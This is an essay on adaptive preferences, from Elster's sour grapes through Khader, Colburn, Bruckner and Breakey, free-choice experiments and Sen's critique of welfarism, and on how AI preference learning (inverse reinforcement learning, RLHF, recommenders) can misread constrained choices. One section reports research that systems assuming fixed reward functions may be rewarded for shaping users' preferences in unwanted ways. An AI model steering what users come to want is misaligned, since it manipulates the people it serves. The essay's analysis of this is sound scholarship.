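# Adaptive preferences and what an AI that learns from human choices should infer from them

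## Adaptive preferences and learning from choices

People often come to want less of what they cannot have, and philosophers and economists call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman lives in a village where the last bus home from the city leaves at six. She has never bought a ticket for an evening concert because she would have no way to get home. A ticket service that learns customers' tastes from their purchases treats her inability to attend as a lack of interest, so it gives concerts a low score for her and stops advertising them to her.

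The term "adaptive preference" goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster, whose model case was Aesop's fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Adaptive preferences have since become a standard problem in development economics and feminist philosophy, where the question is often whether a government or an aid agency should take poor or oppressed people at their word when they say they are content. AI researchers face a similar question because many AI systems estimate what people want from what they pick, click on or rate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical survey of what such systems might aim at, gives adaptation as one reason preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve.

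### Three explanations of one choice

Several different facts about the villager could explain her empty purchase history. She may like concerts but have no way to get to them. In that case the option is missing, and she ranks a concert above an evening at home and would buy a ticket as soon as a late bus began to run. She may never have liked concerts, which is plain dislike and has nothing to do with the bus timetable. Or she may have loved concerts when she moved to the village, missed them for a year or two, and then gone off them, so that she now finds concert halls stuffy and would rather stay in. This is adaptation, because her ranking changed as a result of the missing option.

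An observer who sees only her purchases cannot tell which explanation is right. Adding a late-night bus would help, because she would start going to concerts if only the missing option had kept her away. It would not quickly do much to separate plain dislike from adaptation, because she would stay at home in both cases. To tell those apart, the observer needs to know something about her past, such as whether she went to concerts before she moved, or make a good guess about how her tastes would have developed if there had always been a late-night bus.

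The difference affects what would help her. If the option is missing, it would help to supply it, or at least to mention that a friend with a car is going. She should be left alone if she plainly dislikes concerts. Authors disagree about how to respond when preferences have adapted.

It is easy to overlook an adaptive preference, and also easy to see one where there is none. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reports Serene Khader's warning that researchers may "psychologize" structural constraints. They diagnose a damaged preference when a poor person settles for little simply because there is no better option. Researchers may also misread a trade-off between two things a person values, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

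Still, some data do point to adaptation. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who had a real opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. Since these teenagers could have stayed, a lack of options cannot fully explain their choices. Adaptation is a natural interpretation, but a teenager from a poor family may also have weighed wages against school without any change in taste. David Clark, writing about development studies in 2009, concluded that the evidence on adaptation gives the argument only limited support and is hard to interpret.

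### Preference, choice, happiness and welfare

Telling these explanations apart requires distinguishing terms that everyday speech often conflates, such as "preference" and "desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and ranks one thing against another. A desire involves no such comparison. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) illustrates the difference with Baber's own dieting. Baber no longer craves bread and cheese and walks past the bakery section by habit, but still prefers them to vegetables and tofu, in that Baber would choose them if they caused no weight gain.

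A choice is the act of picking from the available options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists could do without mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far, but many still work with revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices. The villager's case shows two limits of this method. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life, and she has never had to choose between going to a concert and staying at home. Even if she had, her present choices would not show whether her dislike was lifelong or acquired.

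Happiness is a matter of how she feels, and she may be happy at home under any of the three explanations. Welfare, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some tie it to the satisfaction of preferences, though few of them would count every preference a person has. Baber defends a weaker, comparative claim, that someone who prefers one thing to another is better off getting it. A woman may stay with an abusive husband because she believes, with good reason, that she would otherwise be homeless. By Baber's standard she is better off than she would be on the street, but she is still badly off. Her choice shows how she ranks those two bad options, but not what she would choose if she had a better one.

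The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something if one chooses, such as to travel, be educated or be well nourished. The villager lacks the capability to go to evening concerts, however she feels about them.

She may also have no preference about concerts at all. Economists and decision theorists commonly assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them, but real people's preferences often have gaps. Someone who must pick one of five objects, and knows which she likes best, has no need to rank the other four. If a little reflection or experience would fill a gap in only one way, it makes sense to say that the person already had a preference to be found. But some gaps could be filled in several ways. If the villager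 has never heard live music, her eventual opinion may depend on whether her first concert is a good one, and until then she has no preference for an observer to discover.

### Broad and narrow definitions

In its broad sense, an adaptive preference is one that has changed to fit the options a person has. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) grants that all preferences are adaptive in a sense, because people form them with an eye to what they can reasonably expect to get and what they are able to do. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that most adults have given up childhood dreams such as being the best opera singer in the world, and that this is often a good thing. Writers who want the term to cover only problematic preferences therefore add a condition, but they do not all add the same one.

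According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster required the change to happen unconsciously, as a person turns away from a preference to escape the discomfort of holding on to it. The villager who stops liking concerts without noticing why would meet this condition, but a neighbour who reads the timetable, takes up gardening on purpose and comes to love it would not.

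Other authors define adaptive preferences by harm. Under Khader's 2011 definition, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in good ones. A life without concerts can be a good life, so neither the villager nor the gardener has an adaptive preference in this sense. A person who has been short of food since childhood and asks for no more probably does. Elster's definition could easily exclude her, because she may never have felt the frustrated desire that the unconscious process he describes is supposed to relieve.

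Her case is also hard to fit under the broad definition. If she has been used to hunger all her life, her preference has not changed, and she looks like someone who simply wants little food. Khader's third condition avoids this problem because it depends on what she would have wanted in better circumstances, not on what she used to want. But somebody then has to estimate what the same woman would have wanted after a different childhood. Baber's definition of preference requires a similar estimate, since to prefer something, for Baber, is to be disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A student who enrols in Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may therefore have preferred Sanskrit all along. On this view, many people who seem to have adapted their preferences have only lacked options, and their underlying preferences are unchanged. Baber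 reads the fable this way too, arguing that the fox's preference never changed because he would have jumped for the grapes at any moment had they come within reach.

Authors also disagree about what is wrong with an adaptive preference. Some say it reflects a failure of autonomy, or self-government. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, objects that this definition is especially likely to encourage outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives, and prefers a definition based on well-being that leaves room for cultural differences. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* separates two complaints that authors often conflate. A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests, or it may only be a poor guide to what society owes her. A kidnap victim who does not want to be free still has a right to freedom. Likewise, a council deciding whether to pay for a late bus might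 reasonably give little weight to the villagers' contentment without it, even if no councillor thinks them irrational.

The broad definition is a more useful starting point for an AI that learns from choices. It covers any change of preference that fits a person's wants to her options, whether or not she noticed the change or was harmed by it, and leaves open whether anyone should discount the new preference. It does not cover wants that poor options shaped from the start, like those of the woman who has been used to hunger all her life. The AI can misread those wants too.

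### How an AI learns from people

Preference learning is any method by which an AI estimates a reward function from human choices, comparisons, ratings or corrections. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Developers then build or train a system to bring about outcomes with high numbers, so a mistake in the estimate causes a mistake in what the system does.

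One way to get the numbers is to infer them from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and the program finds behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher records a person's behaviour, assumes that the person is acting to collect as much reward as possible over time, with some errors, and has the program search for a reward function that would explain the recording. A function that puts home above concerts explains the villager's evenings, but so does one that puts concerts far above home, provided that the program's model of her situation includes the bus timetable.

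Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, relies on comparisons instead. It starts with a language model already trained to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many comparisons, the developer trains a second model, usually called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people will favour. Its scores then serve as the reward in further training, which makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. People can only compare the answers they are shown. If neither answer to the villager's question about hobbies mentions a lift to the city, her choice gives no direct information about whether she would have liked that suggestion.

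Recommender systems, which pick the videos, products or posts that a person sees, learn from clicks, ratings and other signs of engagement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that many papers in this field treat recommendation as the problem of showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that people find these items the most rewarding. Here too, people can choose only from the items they are shown.

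These methods assume that a person approximately maximises a reward function. The usual mathematical model lets her make errors, so she picks the more rewarding option more often, but not every time. This model handles occasional random slips well, but it handles errors that all point the same way badly, and a missing option produces that pattern if the program wrongly treats it as available. The program also cannot easily learn the pattern of errors from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann which shows that, even with a bias towards simple explanations, behaviour alone cannot separate sensible accounts of a person from absurd ones that fit equally well, including the account on which she is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible. Any program that learns from choices therefore needs some assumptions about the chooser that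 did not come from her choices.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent description of which of these methods developers use to train assistants. Developers used to fine-tune mainly on human feedback. They now also use much other material, including synthetic data generated from written specifications or "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave, but human feedback is still central. A common approach is to train a preference model and use it as the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. Their outline of assistant training does not include inverse reinforcement learning, which matters here mainly because it states openly assumptions that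 the other methods also make. Public information about recommenders is older. The papers on engagement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite date from 2010 to 2018 and describe research models, so they do not establish what any particular company runs today.

Developers who use these methods generally assume that the person's reward function stays fixed while the system learns it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls this unrealistic, because preferences change and AI systems can influence how they change. It argues that the assumption may lead existing techniques to reward systems for influencing users in ways the users may not want. This can happen without anyone intending it. The ticket service stopped advertising concerts to the villager because she had never bought a ticket. If a late bus now starts running, she will still see no concerts advertised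 and buy no tickets, and after some years she may lose interest. The service's low score for concerts will then have become accurate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, then a system that respects people's agency and a system that shapes what they come to want can both succeed.

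## The fox and the grapes in theory and in the laboratory

Suppose a farmer wants to give a spare bunch of grapes to whichever animal wants it most. Aesop's fox, who has just failed to reach some, says that grapes are sour and he does not want any, so the farmer leaves him out. Elster, in *Sour grapes*, objects to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he will not get any. The farmer would be defending the fox's exclusion with a taste that the exclusion produced.

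Elster published the essay "Sour Grapes" in 1982 and a slightly different version in a book of the same name a year later. In it he criticizes utilitarianism, here the view that a society should satisfy people's wants as fully as it can. Richard Holton's preface to the book's 2016 edition picks out two of Elster's (1983) objections. The first is that if wants adapt without limit, people will end up satisfied whatever anyone does, so the theory provides no guidance. The second is that satisfying an adapted want does not seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

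### An argument from the Industrial Revolution

Elster develops both complaints by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. To use invented figures, suppose that people in a pre-industrial village, judging by their current wants, rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and life in a factory town at 5. Industry arrives and their wants grow. Judging by their new wants, they rate town life at 6, their old village life at 3, and life in a richer industrial society that does not yet exist at 9.

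A utilitarian who looks only at rankings cannot say whether the change was good. People ranked the village first before the change and the town above it afterwards, and nothing in the rankings favours one set of wants over the other. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction would conclude that these people should have stayed as they were, because 8 is more than 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. The villagers were content partly because they had never come to want more. If only satisfaction mattered, a government could solve its social problems by handing out tranquillisers, so a large gain in autonomy (roughly, how far people's wants are their own) must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction.

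Elster admits to a gap in this argument. The townspeople may be frustrated because they want more than they used to, or because they have unrealistic hopes of getting it. A utilitarian can reasonably ignore frustration that rests on a false belief, but not frustration that comes from wanting more, and it is hard to tell which is the cause. *The American Soldier*, a classic study of US troops, found more frustration about promotion in services where the chances of promotion were good than in services where they were poor. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by the excessive hopes that frequent promotions encouraged. Elster suggests that it could equally be sour grapes in reverse, in which soldiers with little chance of promotion had stopped wanting it and better chances freed the others to want it again.

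### How adaptation differs from its neighbours

Much of the essay separates adaptation from other processes that look like it, such as learning. Elster borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer does not want to move to the city, moves anyway, and comes to prefer it. Elster would test why by seeing what happens when the labourer returns to the farm. He will go on preferring the city if he learned something about city life, but he will get used to the farm again if he had merely got used to the city. A utilitarian can give extra weight to the preferences of someone who has tried both lives. But if the labourer prefers whichever life he is living, his preferences give no reason to put him in either place.

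Elster knows that this check is imperfect, because addiction can also be hard to reverse and is not learning. The check would still be useful for the villager who lost interest in concerts after years without a late bus. If her old taste comes back after a few months of late buses, and fades again when the buses stop, she had adapted. Some economists use "adaptive" for tastes that change through experience, which is closer to what Elster calls learning.

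A second phenomenon close to adaptive preference is precommitment, where a person deliberately restricts her own options. A couple may marry partly so that a passing whim will not separate them. They want what they can have, but only because they arranged their options to suit their wants. Over time this can turn into adaptation. If divorce is difficult, they may stay fond of each other partly because leaving is hard, and might have drifted apart if it had been easy. Elster notes that some people refuse to marry so that they can be sure their love does not depend on being unable to leave.

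Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the greatest power over people is the power to decide what they want. Elster accepts that rulers benefit when the people they oppress are content, but denies that this benefit explains the contentment. In his view, adaptive preferences come from inside the person. People who cannot change their situation come to want less because constant frustration is unbearable, whether or not anyone planned it. He also condemns deliberate manipulation, but as a separate wrong.

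Some people want things precisely because they cannot have them. Elster calls these wants counter-adaptive, and gives the example of someone who would rather be in London when in Paris and in Paris when in London. He uses an example from the economist von Weizsäcker to show that such wants can do a lot of damage. Suppose someone has half a loaf of bread and one and a half litres of wine, and always craves whichever she has less of. She gladly swaps them for three quarters of a loaf and half a litre of wine, because that gives her more bread. Now she is short of wine, so she accepts a quarter of a loaf and three quarters of a litre. The next swap leaves her with three eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a litre. Each swap gave her more of what she craved, but she now has less of both than when she started. Curing her would make her more autonomous and better fed. Adaptive preferences pose a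 harder ethical problem because curing them can make a person more autonomous but less happy.

The fable may illustrate a false belief rather than an adaptive preference. In La Fontaine's French version, the fox says that the grapes are too green, which is a mistake about the grapes and not a change in his tastes. Elster classes this as wishful thinking or rationalisation. Someone who misses a promotion might say that the bosses are afraid of talented people, which is a convenient belief, or that the top job is not worth having, which is a change in what she values. Only the change in values is an adaptive preference, so a fox that stopped liking ripe grapes would be a better example.

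### Character planning

Elster's most important comparison is with character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires. The ancient Stoic philosophers advised people to train themselves to want only what was in their power. A Stoic who cannot reach the grapes might notice that wanting them makes him miserable, decide he would be better off without the desire, and work to get rid of it. The Stoic and the fox both lose a desire they cannot satisfy, but the Stoic acts on a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire, while a drive the fox is unaware of changes his taste.

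Elster thinks the two processes also often have different results. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so people want less than they could get. It also usually works by lowering people's opinion of what they can't have, whereas someone who plans her character tries to see more good in what she has. A man in a disappointing marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate his wife. Either will reduce his frustration, but learning to appreciate her leaves him with more to enjoy. These are only tendencies, and Elster accepts that an observer generally has to look at how a want formed to tell adaptation from planning.

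That is rarely possible, so a test that works from the outside would help. Elster says he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he will not assume that a want produced in some other way is autonomous. He offers two narrower checks instead.

One check is the freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, Elster concludes that necessity did not shape her want, though other disreputable processes might have. This conclusion relies heavily on his claim that adaptation is reversible. Suppose the late bus has been running for a week and the villager knows she can now go to a concert, but she wants to stay at home. She passes the check even if she lost interest only because she spent ten years without a bus. Past deprivation still swayed the British teenagers' choices about staying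 in education, which suggests that the check could miss real cases of adaptation. An observer who uses it should at least wait to see whether the old want returns.

The other check compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. Let P₁ mean "is strictly preferred to" when the options are S₁, and let P₂ mean the same when the options are S₂. Elster's condition is that there should be no pair of things x and y for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference may not reverse. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can no longer be free, he would rather be a guard than be free, and ranks being a prisoner last. Under Elster's condition, this reversal is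 a failure of autonomy. If the man had only become indifferent between freedom and life as a prisoner, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with a truly Stoic mastery of himself.

The condition sorts the fox and the Stoic correctly in simple cases. Suppose both used to prefer grapes to blackberries but can now reach only blackberries. The fox fails because he comes to prefer blackberries, which reverses his original preference. The Stoic passes because he trains himself not to mind which he gets. But another Stoic might train himself to prefer blackberries, much as the villager's neighbour learned to love gardening, and he would fail even though he planned every step. A fox whose appetite for grapes faded to indifference would pass without having planned anything. Elster offers the condition tentatively, and it seems best to treat a reversal only as a reason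 to look into how someone's preference changed.

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two by how well a person's preferences fit together. On this view, they remain coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. A fox who now despises these grapes, but still loves sweet, juicy fruit and would jump for a ripe plum, has a dislike that does not fit the rest of his tastes. A Stoic who has thought about why he wanted the grapes will have adjusted the related desires too. An observer can look for this kind of mismatch without knowing the person's history, though thorough adaptation might eventually make the related tastes consistent as well.

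### Influences that have to stay hidden

The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that the lack of a definition leaves Elster with two problems. First, Elster's reasoning is circular, because he says that adaptive preferences are bad because they are not autonomous, but describes autonomy only as what remains when adaptation and similar processes are absent. Second, Elster has no firm line between adaptation and character planning. He can't distinguish them by saying that adaptation is unconscious and character planning is conscious, because people form many harmless preferences without thinking about them.

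Colburn also thinks it does not help to say that character planning follows from a second-order desire. He discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a housewife who strongly wants to have only obedient desires. If she wants this because her society offers so little to independent-minded women, her second-order desire is itself adapted, and she is not obviously governing herself when she brings her other desires into line with it. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, rejects Elster's position more completely, arguing that there is no basic conflict between being autonomous and fitting one's desires to what one can achieve.

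Colburn would rather repair the position. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge on reflection that what she pursues is valuable, though she need not actually have reflected. She must also be free of influences that would undermine her reflection. Colburn's main contribution is to describe one kind, covert influences, which could explain her preference only if they were hidden from her.

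He illustrates this with a case from Roger Crisp's work on advertising. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream, and if someone asks them why, they say it is delicious. Suppose an usher tells one of them about the frames. She may decide she has good reasons to want ice cream anyway, or come to see the desire as an irritation and wish it would go away. Either way, she does not sincerely hold a preference that the hidden frames alone explain.

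Aesop's fox is under a covert influence too. He cannot sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while accepting that he believes it only because they hang too high. The Stoic, by contrast, can admit that he trained himself not to want grapes because he could not get any, and still not want them. Colburn concludes that adaptation always depends on a covert influence and that character planning never does, which explains both why adaptation is bad and how it differs from planning.

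The fox is an easy case, however, because his new attitude rests on a belief about the grapes. The villager who lost interest in concerts is harder. A friend might tell her that this happened only because there was no late bus, and she might reply, "You're probably right, but I really don't enjoy them any more." Her taste has not changed after hearing the explanation, so it seems the influence did not have to stay hidden, even though she had not noticed it. Colburn could reply that she was never a case of adaptation in his sense. Then his account gives a good reason to distrust some adapted wants, but little reason to distrust the many that people would keep after a frank conversation about them. An observer can at least find out which kind of preference she has by telling her what probably caused it and seeing whether she keeps it.

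### Wants that survive reflection

Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, thinks that where a preference came from matters less than whether the person would stand by it now. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), quotes his test that an adaptive preference is rational provided that the person would endorse it if she reflected on it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, even if she did not acquire it that way. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to get rich. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Taking tennis away would harm her, and disregarding her love of it because of what her parents did would hardly show her respect.

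The Stoic passes Bruckner's test because he adopted his new preference after reflecting on it. Whether the fox passes depends on whether his belief or his taste changed. If he came to believe that the grapes are sour, reflection should show him that he has no evidence, since he never tasted them. But if his taste changed, he may well be pleased to be rid of a desire he couldn't satisfy, and then he passes. The same fox would violate Elster's ban on reversals if he now prefers blackberries to grapes. Bruckner accepts this disagreement with Elster, since he argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational.

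It is hard to say how much reflection the test should require. Friedman's housewife would approve of her own obedience if someone asked her to think about it for a minute, because she wants to be obedient. Bruckner concedes that not just any reflection is enough, since people can endorse plainly irrational preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But he thinks requiring full information about all the alternatives would be far too demanding. A workable version would fall somewhere in between. For example, we might tell the housewife how her desires probably arose and what lives were open to other women, and then ask her again, though her answer would still depend on who told her and how.

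Breakey builds on Bruckner's test by separating several things that writers have called adaptation. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, a person stops wanting something because wanting it was not making her happy. She may do this through a careful programme or just by telling herself to get over an old lover. Most people want to be happy, so most would endorse such a change. In sour grapes proper, a person goes further and concludes that the thing was never worth having. A woman may be rational to decide against a career because the men around her would make it miserable. If she then concludes that a career would be wrong for all women, including her daughters in a freer country, her conclusion does not follow.

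Breakey draws a political rule from this distinction. Others should respect a person's adapted preference when deciding what may be done to her, but they should not use it to decide which opportunities other people will have, because her reasons for giving something up apply only to someone in her position. The villager's lack of interest would be a good reason not to press concert tickets on her, but it would not justify cancelling a late bus that new residents might want.

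A person may also wrongly endorse an adaptation because she does not know what she is missing. Breakey takes an example from the Stoic Epictetus, who observed that young women learned from men's flattery to put all their hopes in their looks. They may have adapted to what seemed the best route to happiness without knowing that there were better ones or how quickly this one would close. Breakey expects people to endorse adaptations that rest on accurate information and to reject those that rest on mistakes.

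Some evidence suggests that letting go of hopeless aims is good for people. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how people change their goals when they meet obstacles. The review found that adjusting a goal is often better than persisting. This supports the Stoics' advice, but it does not show whether the abandoned goals were worth having. A utilitarian who used it to justify leaving the obstacles in place would be making the mistake that Elster criticized.

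### Brehm's experiment

These arguments assume that people's tastes shift to fit what they can get. Elster suggests that this could happen through the reduction of cognitive dissonance, an idea from the psychologist Leon Festinger. People are uncomfortable when their attitudes clash with one another or with what they have done, and they relieve the discomfort by changing an attitude. The best-known way to measure this is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956.

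*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes the design. Participants first rate or rank items, such as paintings or holiday destinations. They then choose between pairs of those items selected by the experimenter, and finally rate or rank all the items again. The interesting pairs are those that a participant rated about equally at first, because choosing between them is difficult. Participants typically rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected item lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives.

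As Lee and Holyoak (2024) note, researchers have commonly explained the spreading by dissonance. Someone who chooses a toaster over a lamp she likes just as much gives up all the lamp's good points. Those good points conflict with her decision to turn it down, which makes her uncomfortable. If she decides that the lamp was not so nice after all, the discomfort goes away. This sounds much like the fox, and for half a century most psychologists accepted that the experiment showed choices changing attitudes.

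Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the design is flawed because it can produce spreading even if nobody's tastes change. This can happen as long as ratings measure preferences imperfectly and choices depend at least partly on what people really prefer.

Suppose, for example, that a woman's true liking is fixed at 7 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp. She cannot rate her liking exactly, so each rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. She will rate the toaster 8 or 6 and the lamp 6 or 4. The experimenter wants items with equal ratings, and so picks this pair only if she rates both 6, which means she has underrated the toaster and overrated the lamp.

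| | True liking | First rating | Average second rating | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster (chosen) | 7 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Lamp (rejected) | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

She now chooses between them, and takes the toaster because she really likes it more. When she rates them again, her errors are as likely to go one way as the other, so her second ratings will average 7 for the toaster and 5 for the lamp. Her choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed, but it looks as if the toaster has gained a point and the lamp has lost one since she chose. Another participant who truly preferred the lamp would choose it, and her ratings would appear to spread in the same way.

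To check this, a researcher can have the woman rate both items twice before she chooses. By the same reasoning, her second ratings will still average 7 and 5, and she will still choose the toaster. The ratings will spread just as much, even though she had not yet chosen when she gave them. Chen and Risen ran a similar experiment and found spreading that the choice could not have caused. To measure any real effect of choosing, a researcher therefore has to subtract the spreading in a group that chooses last from the spreading in a group that chooses between the two ratings.

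Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that the standard design will show spreading under fairly general conditions. According to *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, the proof is wrong as it stands, because some reasonable models of how people choose meet all the stated conditions but do not produce consistent spreading. So the artefact need not appear in every experiment. The paper still describes the design as flawed, and the toaster example shows that the problem can arise under ordinary assumptions.

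### What remains of the effect

Researchers have since found ways around the flaw. Johansson et al. (2013), for example, showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In such studies, known as choice blindness experiments, the experimenter sometimes secretly swaps the photographs and hands participants the one they rejected. Many don't notice, and explain why they chose it. When Johansson et al. later showed participants the same pairs again, they chose the originally rejected faces more often, and they also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them one at a time. This is hard to explain with Chen and Risen's objection, because if the first choice merely revealed a stable preference, participants should have continued to prefer the face they originally chose.

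*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in total, that used designs free of the artefact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as between small and medium. Choosing something does seem to make people like it a little more, relative to what they turned down.

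Choosing something may not always make people like it more. Economists particularly care about this because they predict people's future choices from their past ones, which works only if choosing does not change preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered test in which participants chose between lotteries for real money. The experimenters in effect randomised the first choices, so these could not reveal what participants already preferred. They found no sign that people came to like a lottery more because they had chosen it. Perhaps a lottery with stated prizes and odds leaves less room for reinterpretation than a face or a painting does. Together, the results suggest a modest effect that depends on what people are choosing between.

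This slightly complicates learning people's tastes from their choices. If a customer takes the toaster, her choice is evidence that she already preferred it, but choosing it may also have made her like it slightly more. If a program treats her next ten choices as ten independent measurements of a fixed taste, its estimates will be more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Turning something down and being unable to have it

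The free-choice experiments are weaker evidence about the fox than they first appear. Brehm's participants rejected an item they could have had, while the fox could not get the grapes and so never rejected them. This matters for explaining the change in preference, because someone who chose the toaster has a decision to justify and the fox has none. By Elster's check, a participant who knew they were free to take either item does not have an adaptive preference. The change is also smaller in the laboratory, where people rate two items about equally and then move them slightly apart, while the fox goes from jumping for the grapes to sneering at them.

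The experiments give some support to Elster's mechanism because they show that people can change their evaluations of items after choosing between them, without learning anything new about the items. They do not show that the mechanism operates when other people or circumstances have removed an option. Showing that requires experiments on outcomes that people did not choose.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, ran two studies in which they asked people about political and social outcomes they could not control, including the upcoming presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. They varied how likely the participants thought each outcome was. People judged a welcome outcome to be less desirable when it seemed less likely, and an unwelcome one to be more desirable when it seemed more likely, but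 only when they cared about the outcome. Dissonance over a past decision cannot explain this, because the participants had made no decision. Their judgments changed with what they expected to get, which is much closer to the fable, though a survey taken before an election cannot show how long such changes last.

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises the most direct test of the fable, a set of six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent with 1,304 participants in all. In five experiments, participants got feedback on a practice round of a cognitive test, and in the sixth, on their academic performance. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each person that they had done well or badly, then asked them to predict how happy they would feel if they did very well in future. Sjåstad explains in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory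 Seem Sweeter?* that failure might make success look more attractive, like the greener grass on the other side of the fence, or less attractive, as it did for the fox.

The results fit the fable. People who were told they had done badly expected a top score to make them less happy than the others expected. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the real test, both groups were equally happy. The people with poor feedback had underestimated how much they would enjoy succeeding. They also played down how much their performance reflected on them or mattered for their future, so the researchers interpreted their low predictions as self-protection. People with a strong drive to achieve were an exception, and expected to be very happy if they improved after failing.

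This result supports Baber's view that the fox wanted the grapes all along. It also fits Breakey's suggestion that, in many of Elster's examples, people hide a desire behind scorn and drop the scorn as soon as they can get the thing. If that usually happens, an observer should be careful about asking people what they want soon after a setback, because their answers will understate how much they would enjoy what they failed to get. It may be better to offer it again and see how they react.

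There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The participants predicted how they would feel rather than ranking the options, and someone who expects little joy from a top score may still want one. All six experiments also come from the same team, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable. The setback was also mild, because the participants had done badly only in a practice round and the real test was still to come. The villager has had ten years to lose her taste for concerts, and in that time she has stopped following the orchestra and made friends who prefer to stay in. She might be as delighted by a concert as the participants were by their top scores, or she might find that she really is bored. No experimenter can deprive people of something for ten years to find out, so the evidence on long deprivation has to come from people whose circumstances have already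 deprived them.

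## Self-reported illness in India and Sen's argument

Some of the best-known evidence on long deprivation comes from health surveys in India, where people who had good reason to feel ill told interviewers they were well. Amartya Sen has used these surveys to argue that nobody should judge deprived people's well-being by how satisfied they are.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that people who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may be used to it, may not know that anything could change, or may have given up hope. It then makes sense for them to enjoy what little they have and to want only what they think they can get, because this saves them from constant disappointment. But it also makes them look less deprived than they are if we measure happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Suppose a farm worker eats once a day and hopes for nothing more, while her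 landlord eats three times a day and longs for a car. A measure of satisfied desires puts her ahead even though she is underfed, so Sen concludes that the measure is at fault.

Sen argues against welfarism, the view that how good a situation is depends only on people's utility, meaning their happiness or the satisfaction of their desires. Utilitarianism is the version that adds up everyone's utility. Sen would rather judge a person's welfare by her capabilities, including whether she can avoid preventable illness.

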